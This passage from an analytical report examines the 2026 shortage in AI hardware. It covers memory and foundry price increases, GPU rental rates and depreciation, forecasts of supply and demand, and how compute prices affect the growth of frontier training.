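The signs of a price decline are clearer for NAND. The contract price in the table fell 8% in November, its first drop in 23 months. TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall* (2026) points out that NAND has six major suppliers, compared with three for DRAM, and that Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders for 2027. Overall NAND contract prices were still rising in the fourth quarter, but TrendForce expects them to fall in 2027.

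### Who pays

Long-term contracts protect the largest buyers. SK hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to such contracts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company told analysts its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, though that includes deals still under discussion. TrendForce estimates that long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of DRAM purchases across the industry. Buyers without these contracts compete for the remaining supply, much as new customers do in the market for rented chips.

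Cloud companies still pay far more for memory than they did before the boom. An AI server with eight GPUs typically has about 2,000 GB of ordinary DRAM besides its HBM. That DRAM cost about $4,000 at 25 cents per gigabit, which is in the middle of Counterpoint's range for the years before the boom. At $1.90 per gigabit it costs about $30,000, an increase of more than $3,000 per GPU. CNAS reports that Meta is keeping some older data centers in use for longer because it cannot get new servers fast enough.

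In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total capital spending rising by half between the two years. On those numbers, spending on everything else would fall by about 9% in 2027. The 2027 estimate may be too high, because TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of that year's memory revenue.

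Phone and PC makers are less able to absorb the cost. Memory accounts for more than 65% of the cost of parts in some phones, according to *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. The table shows IDC's December 2026 forecasts, taken from Mediasat's *IDC* (2026).

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.09 billion (−14%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
| Average phone price | $586 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
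| PCs shipped | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |

IDC expects average PC prices to rise by another 15.7% in 2027. Counterpoint is less pessimistic about phones and expects a decline of 6% that year.

The average phone price is rising partly because cheap phones are disappearing. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, which would cut their share of the market from 42% to 19%. If these phones sell for about $130 on average, their falling share alone accounts for a little over half of the increase in the average price since 2025. Some of the decline will come from phones whose prices have risen above $200. The loss falls mostly on poorer countries. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that IDC expects phone shipments in 2027 to fall 20% in the Middle East and Africa but only 3% in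 the United States.

### When supply might catch up

SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. But it has an incentive to predict a long shortage, because it is negotiating long-term contracts and customers who fear a long shortage accept worse terms. IDC, which sells no memory, expects no relief before the second half of 2028.

Prices may level off sooner. In late November, TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to stop rising in the second half of 2027, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). That would still leave them at or near their peak.

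New memory factories due in 2027 will start raising output only late that year and won't add much before 2028, according to TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026). IDC expects the new output to go first to AI and servers, because those buyers pay more. The brokerage KB Securities, cited in SBS's *KB증권 "삼전닉스 내년 D램값 40% 상승"…낸드도 30% 오를 듯*, expects DRAM demand to grow 25% in 2027 and supply only 18%. It also expects large customers to receive about 70% of what they order, though duplicate orders probably make that shortfall look larger than it is.

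Demand in 2028 is harder to predict. Work has begun on about three quarters of the US data centers due to open in 2027, but not on many of those planned for 2028. If the 2028 data centers are delayed, the new memory factories could open just as demand weakens, as happened in earlier busts.

New Chinese capacity is already affecting NAND. HeadTopics' *HBM 가격 급등, 낸드플래시 하락세...메모리 반도체 양극화 심화* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects a surplus in 2027, partly because YMTC and other Chinese producers are expanding.

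In DRAM, China's contribution is likely to be smaller. IDC (2026) suggested in February that smaller Chinese suppliers might bring some relief. The producers TrendForce names earned about 90% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, and much of the rest probably went to Chinese companies such as CXMT. If Chinese producers made a tenth of the world's DRAM and raised their output by half in a year, total supply would grow by 5%. That would nearly close the gap KB Securities expects in 2027, unless its supply forecast already includes the expansion. Growth that fast would be difficult, partly because US export controls limit the equipment these companies can buy. The extra output would probably go mainly into phones and PCs, so it would do little to ease the HBM shortage.

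## Why did older chips become more expensive too?

Two groups of older chips became more expensive in 2026, so the shortage had spread well beyond the newest processors. The first group is new chips made on mature nodes, which AI servers need for power, control and networking. Prices of mature-node wafers typically rose 5% to 15%, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. The second group is AI chips of earlier generations, such as the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022. Rents for another of these, the H200, more than doubled, mainly because of AI demand.

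### What an AI server needs besides its GPUs

Every AI processor needs many cheaper chips around it. 财联社's *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists power management chips, microcontrollers, sensors and MOSFETs, which are electronic switches. A B200 processor draws about 1,000 watts at roughly one volt, so it needs about 1,000 amps. Electricity reaches the server at a much higher voltage, which power management chips lower by rapidly switching banks of MOSFETs on and off. Another small chip monitors the server and lets operators restart it remotely. Others convert electrical signals into light for the cables between machines.

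Power chips would gain little from a newer node because they have to withstand high voltages and carry large currents that would destroy a 3 nm transistor. Foundries therefore make them on 55 nm and older nodes, often using 8-inch wafers, which have less than half the area of the 12-inch wafers used for newer chips. Even the most advanced packages can contain silicon made on older nodes. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) notes that AI demand is using up 12-inch capacity for 65 nm and 55 nm interposers, the silicon layers that connect logic to HBM.

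These parts add very little to the price of computing. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the B200, everything except logic, memory and packaging costs about $500. If all of those components came from mature nodes and their prices rose by 20%, they would add $100 to the cost of a chip that sells for around $35,000. The greater risk is that a missing part delays a whole server, as missing chips delayed cars in 2021.

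### Less capacity, more orders

TSMC began reducing its 8-inch capacity in 2025 and plans to close some plants by 2027. Samsung is cutting faster. In January, TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) estimated that the world's 8-inch capacity had shrunk by 0.3% in 2025 and would shrink by another 2.4% in 2026.

At the ten largest foundries, 8-inch utilization rose from around 80% in 2025 to nearly 90% in 2026, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026). This implies that output grew by about 10% even though capacity fell by 2.4% (0.976 × 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.098). Without the capacity cuts, the same output would have required about 88% utilization, so most of the rise in utilization came from new orders, and the cuts added only about two percentage points.

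Foundries also switched some of their remaining lines from display drivers and image sensors to power chips, which earn more. Customers who lost capacity turned to Chinese foundries, which account for nearly 70% of the expansion in 12-inch mature capacity. Some of those foundries are now short of capacity too, so the shortage also affects chips that aren't used in AI servers.

TSMC is cutting 12-inch mature capacity more slowly, over one to three years, because its leading-edge customers still need the server controllers and optical chips made on those lines. TrendForce expects the full effect only after mid-2027, since a product moved to another foundry takes nearly a year to reach mass production.

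### Price increases after a price war

Mature-node prices began to rise about three years into the AI boom. *AI demand lifts UMC, VIS, PSMC revenue* (Chen, 2026) reports that foundries fought a price war from 2023 to 2025. Chinese foundries have since eased their price cutting, and Taiwanese foundries have been raising quotes since the start of 2026. Some of the increase therefore only reverses earlier cuts.

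The main Taiwanese foundries besides TSMC are United Microelectronics (UMC), Powerchip (PSMC) and Vanguard International Semiconductor (VIS), which is unrelated to the investment company Vanguard. The 2026 price increase for VIS comes from ZDNet Korea's *대만 UMC·뱅가드 칩 가격 인상*, the PSMC figures from 聯合新聞網's *力積電明年報價喊漲*, and the UMC increase from 聯合新聞網's *聯電法說會／明年ASP看增一成 AI營收占比三年看25%*. The TSMC figure comes from The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*, which cites Nikkei Asia.

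| Foundry | Price increase | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 8-inch foundries in general | 5–15% | second quarter of 2026 |
| VIS, all products | 10% | April 2026 |
| PSMC, customers without annual contracts | 10–15% on some wafers | third quarter of 2026 |
| PSMC | 10–20% (target) | 2027 |
| UMC, average selling price | about 10% (forecast) | 2027 |
| TSMC, 12, 16 and 28 nm | up to 10% | January 2027 |

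UMC's figure includes a shift toward more expensive products, so the increase for an unchanged product is smaller. VIS expects to raise prices in 2027 by at least as much as in 2026 (魏, *〈世界法說〉方略：2027年漲價無可避免 幅度不會低於今年*). For example, two successive 10% increases would raise prices by 21% in total.

Reports of price increases for 2027 still vary widely. In November, chip designers said foundries had notified them of increases from 10% to more than 20%, according to 黃's (2026) *晶圓代工明年再漲價 漲幅最高逾2成*. SETN's *成熟製程需求旺 推動晶圓二哥新評價* gives a research forecast of only 4% to 8% for the first quarter. Both can be right, because notices are often an opening position and an average includes customers who negotiate smaller increases. The designers also want to raise their own prices by April, which gives them a reason to emphasize their rising costs.

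### How much of the mature-node rise comes from AI

Very little of the demand at UMC comes directly from AI. The company expects nearly $300 million in AI-related revenue in 2026, about 3% of its sales, according to MarketBeat's *United Microelectronics Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. Yet its capacity utilization rose from 79% in the first quarter to 92% in the third, with the third-quarter figure reported in 聯合新聞網's *聯電第三季EPS 1.32元 董事會追加32億美元資本支出預算 加速擴產時程*.

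The brokerage Nomura, cited by ZDNet Korea, attributes the price increases to strong sales of Apple devices and orders for analog chips. It also says that customers who wanted to move production to China have mostly done so, which leaves Taiwanese foundries less afraid of losing business. TrendForce adds that China's push for domestic chips filled Chinese plants in 2025, and that PC makers ordered early because they feared AI would take the capacity. VIS and TSMC also face higher costs for equipment and materials.

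AI has a larger indirect effect, which UMC's figure does not include. When another foundry switches a line to power chips and a display-driver order moves to UMC, UMC does not count that order as AI revenue. TSMC's cuts are also partly a result of AI, since it is moving resources to advanced nodes and packaging. AI may therefore explain much of the price rise, but no one has separated its effect from that of other causes.

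UMC's board has approved another $3.2 billion of capital spending, compared with the $2 billion the company plans to spend in 2026. VIS will start volume production at a 12-inch plant in Singapore in early 2027, but customers have already booked all of its first-phase capacity.

### Why an old GPU should lose value

A customer who can choose between an old and a new chip will pay for the old one only in proportion to the work it does:

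rent of old chip = rent of new chip × (speed of old chip / speed of new chip)

An H100 is 0.44 times as fast as a B200 on 16-bit numbers. If B200s were plentiful and rented at their estimated cost of $3.25 an hour, an H100 would be worth $1.43 an hour. At Silicon Data's B200 rent of $6.94 in November 2026, an H100 would be worth $3.05, close to its actual rent of $3.10. A shortage of new chips thus raises the rent of old ones.

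The match is closer than we should expect. Many language-model tasks depend on memory, and in the earlier example a B200 generated 6.6 times as many tokens as an H100. An H100 would be worth only $1.05 for that work. The customers renting H100s presumably include companies with less demanding models and others that could not get a B200.

A chip can stay in use after its rent falls, because its purchase price is already spent and the owner still earns something as long as the rent exceeds the running cost, about 43 cents an hour in the earlier H100 illustration. But CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from a technology policy center at Princeton University, argues that a data center short of power may do better to replace old chips with new ones that earn more per kilowatt. By Nvidia's specifications, a GB200 does three to four times as much 16-bit arithmetic per kilowatt as an A100.

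Many buildings can't support that replacement. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* explains that older data halls supply about 20 kilowatts per rack, while a GB200 or GB300 rack needs 120 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling. Until the owner rebuilds the hall, they have few better uses for its power than running A100s.

### Old GPUs and straight-line depreciation

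Companies usually spread the cost of a chip evenly over its expected life, which accountants call straight-line depreciation. A chip bought for price P and written off over six years has a book value of P × (1 − t/6) after t years. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused hyperscalers of understating their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by assuming chip lives that were too long. *Mind The GAAP Again* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) compares AI chips to Bitcoin-mining machines, whose earning power falls much faster than their book value would under straight-line depreciation.

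Rents moved the other way in 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, found that October rents for every chip it tracked were 9% to 143% above a six-year straight line. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the same two percentages as rises since 1 January. If the Russian report is right, rents on 23 October were above a line starting at January's level by the amounts in the last column below.

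| Chip | Rise since January, Asianet Newsable | Rise since January, Russian report | Implied excess over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% | 181% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% | 144% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 65% | 73% | 100% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% | 78% |
| A100 | some rise | 9% | 26% |

By late October, such a line would have fallen about 13%. If A100 rents were only 9% above it, they would be about 6% below January's level, but Asianet Newsable reports that they rose. Either the Russian report is right about the 9%, or Andreessen Horowitz's line starts at a different point. Rents were above the line on both readings, but the exact margins are unreliable.

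The starting date also matters. *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reported in November 2025 that H100 and A100 rents had fallen in the spring and summer before steadying. H100 and B200 rents then dropped to about 23% below their January level in early 2026, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*. A comparison made at that point would have put them below the line. Andreessen Horowitz also has a financial interest in the argument. a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* announces its investment in the company, which offers protection against falls in GPU resale values as an alternative to straight-line estimates.

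Book value is a poor guide to rent. The owner of a $45,000 chip written off evenly over six years needs $7,500 a year for depreciation, plus interest on the remaining value. At 10% interest, that comes to $12,000 in the first year and $8,250 in the sixth, before running costs. The required rent falls by only about a third even as book value falls to zero, so a rent that has fallen slightly less than book value can still be too low to earn a normal return.

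Resale prices are a more direct test. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value after about four years, whereas straight-line depreciation over six years would leave a third. This roughly agrees with Hashrate Index's asking prices, where a refurbished H100 server costs 76% as much as a new one. According to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier.

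CoreWeave has rented out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. It also re-rented one batch of H100s at 95% of the original price. These are the company's own examples, and its finance chief said that only a very limited share of its fleet was coming up for renewal. ServerNews' *AWS* reports that the head of Amazon's cloud division said it has never retired an A100 server, but warns that such statements help calm investors. Large owners benefit directly from longer server lives. Feeley cites Meta's figures showing that extending the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion.

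Some demand for old chips would exist without a shortage. Newer AI chips are designed less for the high-precision calculations used in scientific computing, and Amazon's cloud chief said that some customers cannot move to Blackwell for that reason. But this demand already existed in June 2025, when Amazon cut its A100 prices by a third, so it cannot explain the increase in 2026.

Old chips also continued to lose value relative to new ones for part of the year. Rents for both the H200 and the newer B200 rose between early March and late April, but the H200's went from 88% of the B200's to 64%. Tunguz reads the widening gap as a sign of depreciation. By October the H200 had recovered this relative loss, since its rent had risen more than the B200's since January.

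### Ordinary processors

Agents also increase demand for CPUs. A chatbot's answer requires little besides GPU time, but when an agent runs a program, tests code or opens a web page, most of the work happens on a CPU. TrendForce expects general-purpose servers, which are built around CPUs, to be a main source of growth for foundries alongside AI in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027科技產業大預測／晶圓代工產業產值年增逾30% 價格普遍調漲*. AMD, which designs CPUs that TSMC makes, expects the server CPU market to reach $220 billion by 2030, DIGITIMES reported in August.

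Newer CPUs compete with AI chips for wafers. Chiam and colleagues forecast that the share of TSMC's 3 nm production left for CPUs, phones and everything else will fall from about 40% in 2026 to 14% in 2027. TSMC's price increases also raise AMD's costs. Intel makes many of its own CPUs, and *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) describes a debate over whether TSMC's increases will let Intel charge more. That debate is much weaker evidence than the rents and contract prices for GPUs and memory. A CPU price increase could also reflect higher wafer costs or Intel's stronger bargaining position.

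## Will prices fall again, and how do they change AI forecasts?

Compute will probably become cheaper again around 2028 or 2029, when the chip factories now under construction reach full output, or sooner if spending on AI slows. Rents for the newest chips were slipping in November 2026, though they remained far above their January level. Forecasters of AI progress watch these prices because lower prices let a developer train with far more compute on the same budget.

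### The case for a tenfold rise

In July 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued that compute could become at least ten times more expensive. He noted that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, while the leading developers' compute grew threefold. If both trends continued, Anthropic would have to earn 3.3 times as much from each unit of compute after one year, and 11 times as much after two.

Part of that could come from moving chips from training to serving customers, but developers are reluctant because they want to train better models. Otherwise the extra revenue has to go to the developers as profit or to the owners of chips as higher rents. Dwarkesh puts Anthropic's margin on serving its Fable models at over 80%, so revenue is about five times the cost of the compute. If revenue per unit of compute rose 3.3-fold at unchanged rents, the margin would reach 94%. He finds that hard to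 believe in a competitive market, so he expects much of the extra revenue to go into rents.

To show how high rents could go, he imagines an AI system that runs on a single H100 and does the work of a human software engineer. At current salaries, that chip would be worth over $250,000 a year, or about $28.50 an hour. This is 15 times the spot price he used and about ten times the $2.74 an hour that H100s rented for in October. Google reportedly already pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200s and GB300s, or $11.20 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price in July.

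Dwarkesh concedes that predictions like this have failed before. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would cost more in 1990 than in 1980, and lost. Dwarkesh thinks compute is different because its supply responds much less to price than the supply of metals does.

### How fast supply can grow

Dwarkesh's figure of threefold yearly growth in capacity depends most on AI taking wafers from other products, and that source of growth is running out. The table shows the product of his three sources of growth, with the growth from taking wafers adjusted to match SemiAnalysis's forecast of AI's share of 3 nm wafers.

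| Period | Better chips | New factories | AI's share of wafers | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 2027 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.43 | 2.4 |
| Year in which AI takes all remaining wafers | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.9 |
| Afterwards | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The factor of 1.4 for better chips is reasonable as an average, but progress comes in jumps. A B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers but uses about twice as much silicon for its logic, so it gets only 14% more speed from the same area. This is because both generations use closely related process nodes. Rubin's move to 3 nm should bring a larger gain.

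The 1.2 for new factories fits the growth of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2025, but it could be too low later in the decade. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an August conversation with Dwarkesh, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, now accepts that it needs to supply mirrors for about 100 machines a year by 2030. That is more than it was planning for earlier in 2026. He said manufacturers could build even more if someone paid every supplier in the chain to expand, but he did not expect that within the next few years.

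He forecast that the world would add 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028, and 90 to 100 in 2029. If computing per watt also rises 1.4-fold a year, the computing capacity added each year would grow 2.3-fold in 2027 and roughly double in both 2028 and 2029. This is close to the path in the table, so supply growth looks likely to slow markedly on either method.

### What compute is worth and what it costs

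The assumption about demand is weaker. Anthropic's run rate grew about 15% a month between April and October 2026, or 5.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, the run rate would reach about $570 billion at the end of 2027, well short of the $1 trillion that tenfold growth requires.

Readers who replied to Dwarkesh's essay also questioned whether a chip's rental price would match the value of its work. One pointed out that even if an H100 could do $250,000 worth of work a year, its rent would depend on how much of that value its owner could capture, and competition between AI developers could pass most of it on to customers. But the same reader agreed that scarcity could keep rents high. AI has no fixed limit on total revenue, unlike Bitcoin mining, where the total payout is fixed and every added machine reduces what the others earn.

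Dwarkesh's own later arithmetic gives a lower ceiling. In the August conversation, he supposed that a gigawatt of chips could do the work of a million office workers paid $100,000 a year each, or $100 billion a year in total. At SemiAnalysis's figure of 480 GB300s per megawatt, that is about $24 per chip-hour, only a little over three times the late-November rental price of the closely related B300. He found the result surprisingly low and thought fully human-level AI would be worth several times more.

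Dylan Patel replied that most cloud companies can't borrow enough to build a data center until a customer has signed a contract, so they agree on a price before construction and have little power to raise it later. He therefore expected most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt a year (less than $4.75 per GB300-hour) even at the end of 2027, compared with $10 million to $15 million (about $2.40 to $3.60 per GB300-hour) in August 2026. Companies that can build without a customer, such as SpaceX and Meta, can wait and charge $25 million to $50 million per megawatt a year.

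In the supply and demand model used earlier, with elasticities of 0.1 for supply and 0.5 for demand, demand would have to outgrow supply fourfold for prices to rise tenfold. But customers have more ways to economize over several years. If the long-run elasticity of demand is 1.5, demand would have to outgrow supply about fortyfold. A brief tenfold spike is therefore much easier to imagine than a lasting tenfold increase.

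### The softer market of late 2026

In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. The Taiwanese outlet NOWNEWS gives that report's main figures. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* and Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* report other price changes.

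| Price | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| B200, on demand | −8.8%, 8–24 November | Ornn's index, in NOWNEWS |
| B300, hourly | −7% since October, to $7.19 | Liquid Compute's index, in Freedom Bunker |
| B300 and GB300 contracts | −10% in November | SemiAnalysis, in IBTimes UK |
| Blackwell leases of 3–5 years | up to −20% from October average | one buyer's deals, in NOWNEWS |
| Multi-year leases on some of the newest chips | −30% to −40% in a few weeks | one executive, in NOWNEWS |
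| SpaceX's rate for small Blackwell clusters | −20% to −35% | SemiAnalysis, in Sen |

The largest price declines are based on the narrowest evidence, while the broader series fell by 7% to 10%. A fall of that size is not unusual. finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026) reports that the B200's spot price on Ornn's index fell 31% in three weeks, from $6.11 on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June. The price had recovered by autumn.

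SpaceX also lowered its rate from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, but the cut looks less dramatic beside the $11.20 that Google pays. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that the research firm New Street Research thinks SpaceX is only moving small customers closer to its bulk rate, and Google's price supports this. SpaceX is also offering 50,000 H200s at about $5 an hour because Anthropic reportedly won't renew its lease on them. That is 23% below Ornn's transaction price of $6.53, but still well above the H200's rent of $3.15 in late April.

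World Journal cites a TechCrunch report of 3 December that the indices from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn had all stayed fairly stable. These indices draw mostly on neoclouds, so they could miss a change at the hyperscalers, which account for most GPU demand. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice their original rate. Those renewals may predate the November decline, and Nvidia has an interest in emphasizing them.

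### Weak demand, tight credit or poor allocation

Demand was not collapsing, because customers were still using more AI even though their spending on it had almost stopped growing. UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September* reports that token spending by customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, rose 42% in July, only 1.5% in August and September together, and 8.9% in the month to 23 October. Ramp's chief economist attributes the slowdown to price cuts and tighter budgets. Kress said token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, which means customers have to use about two and a half times as many tokens to keep spending level. Cheaper tokens can weaken rents on chips even while usage grows, unless each chip's output rises enough to compensate.

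Tight credit affects long leases most, because the customer must be able to commit and the owner must satisfy lenders. This fits the reports that rents have fallen more on multi-year leases than on hourly rentals. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a pessimistic commentary, notes that CoreWeave's 2031 bonds yielded about 18% and that Nvidia had cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion. Expensive credit can lower rents for a while, as indebted owners rush to find tenants, but it raises them later if companies order fewer chips.

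Some of the surplus consists of chips in the wrong place or in clusters that are too small. A US rule of 16 November stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad, and operators in Southeast Asia put B300 chips up for sale. Freedom Bunker cites a reseller who said that B300 rents inside China had risen nearly 10% since mid-November, while US rents fell. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were rising for large blocks of chips with fast networking and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000. Musk sells computing time and was also trying to rent some, so he is not a neutral source. But large training runs do need many well-connected chips, which a startup's leftover servers can't replace.

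At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. One well-known startup was reselling capacity even though its monthly revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars. Such resales show that some companies rented too much capacity, not that the chips have no use. Credit and allocation explain the November declines better than a collapse in use does, though slower growth in customers' spending probably contributed.

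### What prices do to training compute

The compute a developer can use for training equals its training budget multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Growth follows the same rule:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar

If spending grows 2.5-fold a year for three years, training compute grows 16-fold in total at flat prices. It grows 52-fold if operations per dollar keep rising 49% a year, as they did from 2023 to 2025, but only 7-fold if the price of an operation rises 30% a year.

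For the whole industry, spending and price are not independent. Buyers can only get the computing power that manufacturers supply, so

growth in price per operation = growth in spending / growth in supply

If spending grows 2.5-fold a year and supply threefold, the price falls 17% a year. If supply growth slows to 1.7-fold, the same growth in spending raises the price by 47% a year without increasing the industry's total compute beyond that supply. An individual developer can still increase its compute faster by taking a larger share. Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would together take 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027, up from about 30% in 2026.

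By the same relation, prices could fall without a boom in supply if spending grew more slowly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus* reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028 and about 40% for 2029 and 2030. The new forecast for 2030 is $923 billion, a little more than twice the 2026 figure, which implies growth of roughly 20% a year. If supply grew 1.7-fold a year, the price of an operation would fall by nearly 30% a year. SemiAnalysis also cut its estimate of the silicon that manufacturers will ship through 2030 by 17%, so supply might grow more slowly too.

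In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) applied the same arithmetic to the largest training systems. Each year between 2024 and 2026, their cost grew about 2.35-fold and operations per dollar 1.42-fold, so their speed grew 3.3-fold. If that continued, a system in 2028 would cost $140 billion and could train a model with about 5 × 10^28 operations. A system in 2030 would cost $770 billion, which Nesov considers unaffordable unless AI becomes far more useful first. Developers may use much less than the projected hardware capacity on one model. Nesov expected enough hardware for about 4 × 10^27 operations in 2026, but Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26.

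Once spending stops growing, training compute can grow only if computing power gets cheaper. Nesov calculates that if compute per dollar rises 1.4-fold a year, it would take about 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase in training compute he projects for 2022 to 2028. At 1.2-fold a year it would take 42 years, and if prices stayed flat, it would never happen. Chip designers could lower prices by giving up their margins, but Nesov estimates that this could save at most about 60% of a system's cost, equivalent to less than three years of progress at the 1.4-fold rate.

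### Longer waits between investments

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI argued that compute would grow more slowly even if the money were available in principle. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They prefer to expand in steps and check the returns on each step before paying for the next, and each step takes longer as projects grow.

| What the next step requires | Investment | Lead time |
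|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers devoted a larger share of their compute to training.

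The slowdown had not appeared by 2026. Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would each grow from about two gigawatts or less to more than five during the year. Developers signed contracts years ahead instead of waiting for returns, and some builders worked much faster than usual, with xAI finishing its first Colossus data center in 122 days. But the tighter credit of late 2026 resembles what Epoch AI described, because lenders want to see revenue before they fund the next expansion.

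### How far better algorithms make up for expensive hardware

Developers also find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into one capability score for each model, C, and related it to the operations used in training, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, with each family trained using a single recipe. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

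The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues had only four models in each family, and the Llama 3.1 family gave a much higher estimate than the other two. They also had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives an older estimate of about threefold a year, which counts only the initial training on text.

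For a fixed level of ability, such gains easily outweigh higher hardware prices. A sixfold yearly improvement would cancel a tenfold rise in hardware prices in about 15 months, and a threefold improvement would do so in just over two years. Dwarkesh expects expensive compute to price out uses such as short AI-made videos, but several of his readers replied that a video of today's quality will probably still become cheaper because it will need much less compute.

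Progress at the frontier depends more on prices, because better algorithms also help rival developers, who still compete on compute. The formula roughly estimates the effect. The table uses the central estimates and the three price scenarios above, with spending growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Price of an operation | Training compute after three years | Gain in capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a third a year | 52-fold | 1.55 |
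| Stays flat | 16-fold | 1.35 |
| Rises 30% a year | 7-fold | 1.22 |

For comparison, the best models' scores had been rising by 0.55 a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, rising prices would mean about seven months less progress over three years than the old price trend. The gain over those three years would be 21% smaller, or 14% to 25% smaller if k and b come from a single Llama family.

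This calculation probably understates the effect, because it assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace however much compute costs. When compute is expensive, researchers test new ideas with fewer or smaller experiments. One reader of Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half. If so, a price increase that began in 2026 might not slow research noticeably until 2028 or later.

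## Who can still afford to train frontier models?

Leading AI companies can still pay for frontier training because one training run is a small part of what they spend. A run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $120 million to $200 million in chip time at 2025 and 2026 rental prices. Universities could not afford that even before prices rose. The shortage most hurts newer companies that could pay for a run but cannot commit to years of computing in advance.

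### The price of one run

Since most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a run of that size is a reasonable example of frontier training. The very largest models may have taken more, as Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The number of chip-hours a run needs is

chip-hours = operations / (peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

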